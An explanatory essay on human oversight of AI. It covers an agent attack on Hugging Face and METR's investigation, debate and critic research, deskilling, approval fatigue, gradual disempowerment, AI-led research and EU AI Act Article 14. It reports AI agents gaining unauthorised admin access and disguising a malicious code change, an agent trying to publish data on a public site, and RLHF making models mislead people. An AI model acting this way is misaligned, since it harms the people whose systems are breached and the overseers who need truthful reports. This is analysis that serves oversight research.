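OpenAI's staff had the formal power to stop the test at any point in this timeline. Stopping it on 27 June would have ended the run two weeks before the attack and prevented the harm. By 20 July, stopping it could still protect OpenAI's own network, where the agents had gained administrator access the day before, but it was too late to help Hugging Face, which had ended the intrusion itself a week earlier.

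The attack was also fast. OpenAI found that the agents went from a first foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A team that learned of such an attack in the evening and waited until the next morning to discuss it would be too late.

Speed explains only part of the failure. Nearly seven weeks passed between the first signs in May and the attack, and responders had looked into the agents' activity twice, so they had time to act. One team had seen the message board, another dealt with the outage, and its leaders treated the trouble as an ordinary security fault they could repair. Each group might have described its own part correctly, but nobody had combined what they knew.

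According to OpenAI, the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. METR did not assess that claim because safeguards were outside the scope of its investigation. OpenAI also stresses that the test ran without the protections it gives customers, including a second model that reviews risky actions, which it says would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But an alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and the people who received the June alert investigated and let the test continue.

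A new rule deals with that problem more directly. If OpenAI's safety, security and research teams receive a severe alert and cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June someone had to find a reason to stop. A responder who does not understand what the agents are doing can still follow the rule, because her uncertainty is enough to require a pause. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. False alarms will interrupt work, and OpenAI may be tempted to relax the rule if most pauses turn out to be unnecessary.

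### Judging work that one could not do

More time would not have helped a responder who could not interpret what she saw. But overseers do not always need to be as skilled as the system they oversee, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. For example, a person can check a finished sudoku that she could never have solved.

Computer-checked proofs are the clearest case. A human or an AI writes a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If any step fails, the checker rejects the whole proof. A reader who trusts the checker does not have to follow a thousand-page argument. She still has to read the theorem's statement to make sure it is the one she wanted proved, because the checker also accepts correct proofs of other theorems.

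Most of what an overseer approves has no such checker. A doctor's advice may take years to prove right or wrong. A program can pass every test its programmers thought of and still fail on an unusual input, and many programmers in the experiment on hidden defects missed failures of this kind. Safety claims are particularly hard to check. A single dangerous behaviour disproves the claim that a new AI system is safe, but a reviewer who finds none may have looked in the wrong places.

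The engineer who approves a new AI system each month has both kinds of work. She can confirm fairly easily that the new model runs faster or scores higher on a test. It is much harder to check whether the model will behave well in situations nobody tested, and her approval depends mainly on that. If her company gives her only speed and test results, she may understand every page and still learn little about the danger.

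### Help from other AI systems

One proposed solution is to let AI systems help the overseer. In a debate, two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person who knows less than either system judges which answer is right. Proponents hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, which would let the judge find the truth without knowing the subject.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their judges answered questions about short stories they had not read. Two language models that had the text argued, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and software marked which of their quotations appeared in the story. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers.

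That is a large improvement, but these judges lacked information more than ability. They could have answered most of the questions by reading the story, and marked quotations gave them parts of it they could trust. An accurate quotation is less useful to an engineer who cannot follow the mathematics in it. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of tasks, using weaker models as stand-ins for human judges. Debate produced better results than the judge answering alone when only the debaters could see the text. The results were mixed when both sides had the same information, as in mathematics.

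*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debates with advice from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of cases after a debate and 74% after hearing only one side. The study also compared human debaters with AI ones, which argued less skilfully. Judges were more accurate with humans than with AI when they heard a debate, but less accurate when they heard a single adviser. An overseer who relies on one AI system may therefore do worse as that system gets better at arguing.

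In another arrangement, a model acts as a critic and points out possible faults. *LLM Critics Help Find LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes a model that OpenAI trained to criticise computer code written by other models. On naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its criticisms to those of human contractors in 63% of cases, and it caught more bugs than the contractors did. It also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a reviewer to change code that was already correct. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

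A model's criticism of a program helps most when the reviewer can check it. She can do that if the criticism includes a specific line and an input that makes the program fail, because she can try the input. If she can't follow the reasons for a claim that the whole design is unsound, she has to trust the model or ignore the claim.

Training can also make the help misleading. Many developers train models by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people between three and ten minutes to judge a model's answers before and after such training. The training made the model more convincing but no more accurate. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. Nobody had instructed the model to deceive people. The participants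 might have caught more errors with more time, so too little time and too little expertise can make each other worse.

All these experiments used models much weaker than today's, and the researchers knew the right answers. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack involved a current system, and the investigators did not have the right answers to check against. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, many of them millions of words long or nearly so. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all, even if each were only 750,000 words long. The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

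These analysis agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. When an attacking agent hid a malicious change to Hugging Face's code behind a harmless description, one analysis agent's summary did not make the deception clear. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

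GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They tried to check its work by hand, but it had produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it difficult to follow, and they could not check it all. They could not read all the records they had started with either, and in the end they deferred to the model "to a substantial extent".

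They also say that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI, and there is no reason to doubt it. Imperfect help is better than leaving nearly all the evidence unread. But even this specialist team came to depend on a model's judgement of how copies of itself had behaved, and most overseers will have less skill and less time.

### How overseers lose their skill

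Expertise can also fade because the automation works. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave operators to watch the process and take over when something goes wrong. Operators who seldom control the process by hand gradually get worse at it, but taking over in abnormal conditions requires more skill than ordinary operation.

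Bainbridge also saw that operators have too little time. A designer gives a decision to a computer because it can weigh more factors or work faster than a person. The operator then cannot check in real time whether the computer is deciding correctly, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an impossible task. She wrote about plants in which one computer controlled one process, so her objection applies even more strongly to a company with 1,000 agents.

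Some evidence for loss of skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies but still did some without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 done without AI, a fall of about a fifth. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

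The study has important limits. It compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. The number of examinations nearly doubled after the AI arrived, which may have left doctors more hurried or tired, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took thousands of examinations to build. The doctors may have concentrated less when the software was off because they were used to it pointing things out. That would be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill, but a missed growth would be just as bad for the patient.

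A slower effect, the loss of expertise between generations, may matter more for AI development. Bainbridge observed that the operators of her day had learned by running plants by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skill. Among the programmers who supervised a coding agent, the advanced ones caught far more hidden defects than the beginners. If agents do most of the work that beginners used to learn from, companies may have fewer advanced programmers to assign as overseers in ten years.

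Practice can slow the decline. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if that was impossible. A hospital could ask doctors to do some examinations without AI, and the rent office could have clerks decide a few cases a week from the file alone. Both would work more slowly in order to keep a skill they rarely use. Bainbridge also pointed out that a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. The engineer could practise on old proposals with known flaws and still miss a new kind of flaw.

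Loss of skill weakens the case for first securing people's ability to stop AI systems and improving oversight later. That plan assumes that an institution can restore meaningful oversight whenever it decides to fund it. A city that has automated its decisions on rent benefits for a year can probably rehire the clerks who made them. After fifteen years, many of those clerks will have retired, and the city may have to teach the benefit rules to new staff using cases that the software decided.

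## Gradual delegation: how decisions pass to AI while sign-off remains

A city is unlikely to hand all its rent decisions to software in one vote, but it could do so gradually, through steps that each look sensible. At first, clerks make every decision themselves. Then the software drafts the decisions and clerks examine each draft. When the drafts prove good, clerks examine only a sample, and in the end they sign whatever the software produces. The rule that a clerk must approve every decision can stay the same throughout.

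### Ten small steps

Suppose the software already drafts all 600 daily decisions, and one of 25 clerks spends twenty minutes examining each draft. At the start of every year, the manager picks the 20% of still-examined decisions that seem safest and lets clerks sign those unread. After n rounds, the share of decisions that anybody examines is 0.8^n, which is about 11% after ten rounds.

| Rounds completed | Decisions signed per day | Decisions examined per day | Share examined | Clerks needed to examine them |
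|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 600 | 100% | 25 |
| 1 | 600 | 480 | 80% | 20 |
| 3 | 600 | 307 | 51% | 13 |
| 5 | 600 | 197 | 33% | 8 |
| 10 | 600 | 64 | 11% | 3 |

The manager made ten small choices that together left 89% of decisions unexamined, an outcome nobody had decided on. Each time, she could point to a year in which little had gone wrong.

Her yearly comparisons would also reassure her. If the software gets 2% of decisions wrong, it makes 12 errors a day. Clerks who spot 80% of the errors in the cases they examine miss two or three of these at the start. If the errors are spread evenly, the first round lets through about two more a day, but the tenth adds only about a quarter of an error. Each year's increase is smaller than the last, yet after the tenth round the office misses eleven of the twelve daily errors, up from two or three.

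Assuming that errors are spread evenly is pessimistic, since the manager chose the cases that seemed safest. If she chose well, the unread decisions contain few errors and delegating them was good management. But she relied on what she knew at the time, and when the benefit rules change or the supplier updates the software, errors may appear in a type of case that no clerk has opened for six years. Examining a random 5% of the unread decisions would help the office notice these errors. That is about 27 cases a day, or roughly one clerk's work, but the post would be easy to cut when the budget is tight because the clerk would seldom find an error.

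### What users of coding agents approve

Programmers have gone through a similar sequence much faster than the imaginary city. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention to the requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* puts the approval rate at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97% by August 2026.

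Most of those requests were probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, so careful users would have approved nearly all of them too. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what.

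Many users had stopped approving individual requests. As of June 2026, about half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off.

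As people gain experience with AI agents, they seem to replace approval in advance with watching and stepping in. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces an Anthropic study that describes "a steady accumulation of trust". According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with 750 or more. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% for beginners to about 9% for experienced users.

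People also take bigger decisions more seriously. Users refuse 3% of Claude Code's requests for individual actions but 39% of its plans. This is some evidence that delegation moves human judgment to fewer, larger decisions instead of removing it. However, a user may reject a plan because she prefers another design, without having noticed any danger. Some dangers also arise after she has approved the plan. In one session at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, which the user could hardly have foreseen from the plan.

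An automated check called auto mode, which lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones, stopped that upload. In August 2026, Anthropic began making it the default for most individual and team plans. In the experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the total to 943. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen the mode themselves, and an AI model graded the harm.

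Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because it sells an agent that gets more done when it does not have to wait for approval. Even if the true difference is smaller, the experiment strongly supports delegation. Human approval had become nominal, and replacing it with a decent automated check made people safer. In such cases, red lines that require human approval could protect the weaker of two safeguards. But someone still has to decide what the check should block and notice when it fails, and Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

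Delegation extends beyond programmers. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that people delegated tasks with real consequences in more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations studied by independent groups, including researchers at Stanford and Oxford.

### Why competition might take the choice away

A programmer who tires of approving an AI's requests and turns approvals off can turn them back on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that whole societies may be unable to reverse their delegation to AI, and that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever plots to seize power.

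Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions serve people reasonably well today because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because institutions depend on people's work. That dependence gives institutions a reason to keep people alive, educated and fairly cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate it because we have never seen an economy without it. Wages have made up around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People can reliably buy coffee because they have money, which most of them have because somebody needs their labour.

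If AI can do most work better and more cheaply than people, competition rewards whoever delegates to it first. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that give AI systems substantial authority, perhaps until they can no longer compete. An AI system works without rest, and its owner can copy it for the price of the computing power. Employers also face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes for human workers, but few equivalent costs for AI. People stop training for jobs they expect to be automated, and the resulting shortage of skilled workers makes automation more necessary.

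Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them. Drawing on Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would need its citizens less. Culture would also change if AI systems spread ideas among themselves, because this would remove a limit on harmful ideologies, which have so far depended on human followers and tended to die out when they destroyed the communities that held them.

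The rent office depends on people in the same way, on a smaller scale. Twenty-five clerks who examine cases have far more leverage than three. They can refuse to apply a cruel rule, go to a newspaper or strike, so the city has to keep them at least moderately convinced that the work is decent.

Examining a decision takes twenty minutes and signing it takes seconds, so a company under competitive pressure can drop the examination and keep the signature for as long as a law or a worried customer requires it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, we should expect companies to keep producing valid approvals long after people have stopped deciding much.

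People would not necessarily become poor at first, either. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy through shares or government payments but lose their say in what the economy is for. In absolute disempowerment, which is worse, people struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI systems outcompete them for these resources. In their simplified model, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, so good wages would be poor evidence that nothing was wrong.

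### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Earlier machines displaced workers, but people generally ended up richer and in new jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may be different, because those machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the thinking around them. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person has to know what to calculate. If AI can do that thinking too, the new jobs may also go to AI. Their argument depends on a forecast that AI will become a good substitute for people in nearly all mental work.

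*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, noting that such accounts assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. This is a strong assumption, because recessions, accidents and elections would come along the way, and people would hold most of the votes and property for much of it. A gradual process also gives opponents more time than a sudden takeover would.

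Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that people may fail to coordinate because each institution puts pressure on the others. For example, a government might try to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from AI would spend some of their profits on influencing the government and the public. This is a good explanation of why resistance would be difficult, but it does not establish that resistance would fail, since rich industries have lost political fights before.

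Another objection is that oversight can give a company a competitive advantage. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* ("AI Has Begun to 'Improve Itself': Are We Really Finished?", 2026) points out that scientific breakthroughs and choices between values have no ready-made test. If a developer lets AI grade itself on a substitute measure, the AI may learn to exploit the measure while its real ability declines. A company that stopped examining its AI's work could lose to a more careful rival.

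This objection is strongest where the company pays for its own mistakes. According to internal documents, the insurer Cigna expected unexamined denials to save money. Patients bore the cost of the wrong ones, so competition would not have corrected the practice.

Kulveit and colleagues do not think AI systems that faithfully obey their owners would be enough to keep people in charge, because an obedient system does what its owner wants, and what a company wants depends on what it is rewarded for. A tenant who owns neither the rent software nor the company that makes it gains little from the software's obedience.

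The full scenario remains speculative, and Kulveit and colleagues present it as a risk. The case for meaningful oversight requires only the more modest claim that organisations have a continuing incentive to examine less. Some evidence already supports this claim. Anthropic reports that, in organisations that have adopted auto mode, the people who use it complete about 25% more pull requests, which are bundles of code changes submitted for inclusion in a shared program. Some of that difference may arise because the most productive programmers adopted it first.

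### Who leads the research in AI laboratories

AI laboratories are under the same pressure, and some now publish figures on delegation. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and later 75%, with human developers reviewing it. These figures describe the stage at which AI does the work and humans review it, but they do not measure how thorough the review is.

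Google DeepMind has published more detail. As of September 2026, according to Huxiu, AI made 91.3% of the laboratory's code changes, but only 11.9% of pull requests counted as fully autonomous. DeepMind counted a pull request as autonomous if it involved fewer than three rounds of human instruction and the AI did essentially all the rest. In the other 88.1%, people had to set the direction, correct the AI repeatedly or rewrite important parts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, accordingly finds that AI has automated some parts of AI research while people remain involved, but has not significantly accelerated the whole process.

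Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work. Anthropic also delegated part of the measurement to AI, since the estimate relies on ratings by its own models.

The 26% and the 11.9% are not comparable, because one concerns research work and the other counts bundles of code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses other measures, including how researchers spend their time, how many lines of code change and how much agents cost relative to human labour.

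None of these figures directly measures how closely people examine the AI's work. A DeepMind engineer who types "try again" three times has given three rounds of instruction without understanding anything, and her pull request counts towards the 88%. Another engineer might give one instruction and then spend two days reading the result. Her pull request would count as fully autonomous, although her oversight was much better. The 26% would also be the same if a team examined the research that Claude led more carefully than the research its own members led.

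METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, spent 11 weeks between August and October studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

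AI agents did much worse when they had to come up with a research idea by themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), researchers at Epoch AI asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, so the score may not generalise. Anthropic also tested smaller research decisions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. It took difficult moments from real research sessions and checked whether Claude could choose a better next step than the researcher had. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

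That last result matters for oversight even if AI is still poor at inventing whole techniques. A researcher who knows that Claude usually chooses the better next step has good reason to let it choose, and much of research consists of such choices. She may keep approving every step while her own judgment affects fewer and fewer of them.

### Self-improvement with a signature

*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that on 29 November 2026 the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress. He meant that AI helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. He may have used the term more loosely than the October report did, or AI may have improved each model without speeding up progress beyond the earlier trend. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build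 Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs by itself and stressed that people would keep oversight of it.

Most loss-of-control red lines would allow self-improvement of that kind. A harder case is a laboratory where an AI system proposes the research, runs the experiments, evaluates the results and then recommends training a successor. A manager receives a two-page summary, also written by the system, and signs it. The scientists in Beijing wanted to prohibit self-improvement without "explicit human approval and assistance", and it is unclear whether this system has crossed their line.

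On one reading, this does not break the ban. The manager's approval is as explicit as it could be, and the company assisted by supplying the computers, electricity and staff. The ban is meant to stop systems from acting without permission, and this one requested approval and waited for it. The manager could have refused, and the company has to answer for her decision. Under this reading, a company can also tell whether it is complying, and an inspector from a rival country can check.

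On the other reading, the system has improved itself without human approval in any sense worth protecting. If a patient signs a consent form in a language she cannot read, a decent surgeon will not consider that she has consented to the operation. The manager is in a similar position, because everything she knows about the proposal comes from the system that recommended it. If she would have signed any summary she was given, the system's recommendation decided the outcome and her signature only delayed it. "Assistance" would also mean very little if it included paying the electricity bill.

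Researchers disagree in much the same way about what is happening in the laboratories. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes some observers who expect fully automated research to impair people's ability to understand and control AI, and others who regard AI in research as a mundane extension of existing tools. The ban on self-improvement hardly applies if the system is just a tool that the laboratory used to improve the model. But if the system is doing the research itself, only the manager's signature distinguishes the work from what the ban prohibits.

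The wording favours the first reading, because the clause does not require the approver to know anything. The second reading fits the purpose better, because scientists wrote the clause to guard against a loss of control, and the manager controls very little.

But under the second reading, the laboratory could cross the line without anybody doing anything new. In January, the manager may understand the proposals well enough to refuse a bad one. By December, they have become longer and stranger, and she no longer understands them that well, though she has signed off in the same way every month. Nobody could say when the laboratory crossed the line. Companies would fairly object that they can't obey a prohibition if they can't tell when they are breaking it.

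Outsiders would find it even harder to tell. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to withhold information that could help its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Even with that access, the evaluators would find the manager's signature more easily than evidence of what she understood when she signed.

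### Taking decisions back

Delegation is formally easy to reverse, but reversing it may bring back only the sign-off, without careful review. A Claude Code user can return to manual approval by pressing two keys, and the city can order its clerks to open every file again. But when testers approved commands manually, they caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones. The automated check also returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so it relies on human attention just when something unusual is happening.

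Restoring examination is harder, and it gets harder with every round. After the first round, the rent office needs five more clerks and still has twenty doing the work. After the tenth, it needs 22 more and has only three to train them. Automation causes a general loss of skill, and those three may also be out of practice on the kinds of case the software has handled longest.

The office also has a backlog of about 960,000 decisions that it signed unread over the ten years, assuming 250 working days a year. The original 25 clerks would need more than six years of working full time to review them. The city could examine a sample, but if it found a fault from the fourth year, it would owe money to tenants who had moved away or lost their homes long ago.

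Meanwhile, other people have come to depend on the faster process. Landlords expect an answer the same day, and the council has spent the clerks' salaries on something else. A company also has competitors. If auto mode really does raise output by 25%, giving it up would cut the company's current output by a fifth while its rivals lost nothing. The company might still accept that loss after a disaster, but it is less likely to if the only reason is an auditor's opinion that its managers no longer understand what they sign. A rule that bound all competitors would reduce the disadvantage, but it would not restore the lost staff.

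AI development carries an added risk because each system helps to build the next. The rent office can correct one decision without changing the others. But if the engineer who approves a new model every month finds a serious flaw in one she approved a year ago, eleven later models may have inherited it through the code, training data or research ideas that earlier models produced. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic worries that under full recursive self-improvement, flaws that are rare at first could build up, becoming more common and harder to understand until people can no longer control the systems.

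The engineer's company could return to the last model she properly understood, if it had kept a copy. In the first month, that would mean losing a few weeks of progress. After a year or two, it might mean going back to a model so far behind the competition that nobody would buy it, and managers would have to agree to that on the word of the same engineer who had approved every model since.

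## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: a legal duty of effective oversight

None of the proposed red lines would require the engineer's company to make sure she can still judge what she approves. The EU's AI Act imposes a roughly similar duty, but on other organisations and for other systems.

The Act, in force since August 2024, places its strictest requirements, apart from outright bans, on high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety parts of products, that EU law already regulates. Others are high-risk because of their use, for example in education, hiring, credit scoring or public benefits. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The city's rent software would probably be high-risk, unless it is too simple to count as AI. Under the Act, the software's supplier is the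 "provider" and the city is the "deployer", and each has its own duties.

### What the supplier must build

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the article's text as amended to July 2026. The first paragraph requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use, with suitable on-screen tools. The article does not define "effectively". The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, defines effective oversight as human involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm. The clerk who sees only a name and a case number would not meet that definition. But the EDPS says it is not interpreting the law, and a supplier could argue that the Act requires only that effective oversight be possible.

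Under the second paragraph, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the supplier could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters most where risks remain after the supplier has met the Act's other requirements. The overseer therefore has to deal with the errors that testing and good data did not remove, which may well be the hardest to notice.

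The third paragraph requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The supplier can build a measure into the system where that is technically feasible, specify one for the user to carry out, or do both. The rent software's supplier could display the applicant's file next to each decision. It could instead write in the manual that clerks need access to the other department's database. That would cost the supplier almost nothing, and the city would have to arrange the access.

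The fourth paragraph is the most detailed. The supplier must deliver the system in such a way that the overseer is able to:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- (b) "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act names as automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
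- (e) intervene, or stop the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a supplier can argue about how much a given system needs. A person may also have a control but be unable to use it. The EDPS gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. An automatic system sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly, and pilots, who had received too little information and training, hesitated or struggled to override it in emergencies.

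The last paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. One refusal prevents action, so this rule is stricter than the one in the hypothetical office that acted only when two reviewers both objected. If each person spots 80% of false matches and their errors are independent, only 4% of false matches get past both. But if each also wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, together they will reject almost 10% of them.

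The word "separately" matters because two people who start from the same confidence score may make the same mistake. However, if lawmakers consider the second check disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for police, migration, border control and asylum work, where a false match could deprive someone of their liberty.

### What the city must add

A supplier cannot hire the city's clerks or decide how many cases they handle. The second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

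Authority is the clearest of these. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. According to the EDPS, advisers could formally override it, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An employer that discouraged or banned overrides of a high-risk system under the Act would have trouble claiming that its overseers had authority.

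The "support" required by Article 26(2) is vaguer. A clerk with 48 seconds per decision could reasonably say that he lacks it. The city could reply that Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities when they implement the supplier's oversight measures. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) specifies how long a review should take.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. They must also keep the logs the system generates, to the extent that they control them, for at least six months. An inspector could use these logs to see how quickly clerks have been signing recently, but they would be much less help to an office that discovers a fault dating from six years ago.

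This summer, lawmakers weakened a separate provision of the Act on staff's general knowledge of AI. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they need only take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers cited the burden on smaller companies. This change does not affect the separate duty to assign competent overseers to high-risk systems, so it does not excuse a city that appoints an untrained clerk.

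### Comparing the Act with the four conditions

Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for an effective overseer were causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The Act covers them very unevenly.

| Provision | Condition it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a): understand and monitor the system | Epistemic access | Whether she has time to monitor it |
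| 14(4)(b): remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access, and perhaps self-control | Whether awareness changes what she does |
| 14(4)(c): interpret the output | Epistemic access | Whether she can tell that an output she understands is wrong |
| 14(4)(d): disregard, override or reverse | Causal power | Whether she pays a price for doing so |
| 14(4)(e): intervene or stop | Causal power | Whether she notices the danger in time |
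| 26(2): competence and training | Epistemic access | How much she needs |
| 26(2): authority | Causal power | Whether an override takes seconds or an afternoon |
| 26(2): support | Self-control, if support includes a bearable workload | Whether it does |

Power and knowledge get most of the attention. This is already far more than the Beijing clause on self-improvement offers.

Both provisions cover self-control only weakly, because neither mentions boredom or fatigue. Paragraph 4(b) is meant to keep overseers aware that they may rely too much on the machine, which is a different problem from being too tired to look at it. A court might interpret "necessary support" to include breaks, staffing and rotation, but the wording doesn't require that interpretation.

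Neither provision addresses fitting intentions. That is understandable, since a supplier can't build goodwill into a product and an inspector can't measure it. But the law can regulate incentives without judging anyone's intentions. Neither provision expressly stops the city from paying clerks by the number of decisions they sign, or from requiring a two-page explanation for every rejection and none for an approval. The EDPS also warns that overseers may fail to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right.

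### Why the Act names one bias

Laux and Ruschemeier, both legal scholars, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, already included the reference, but they found little explanation of it in the records. The European Parliament had discussed the problem more fully, citing experiments, accepting that putting a human in the loop is not always feasible, and noting that people who rely on AI miss opportunities to develop their own skills. This discussion does not appear in the final Act.

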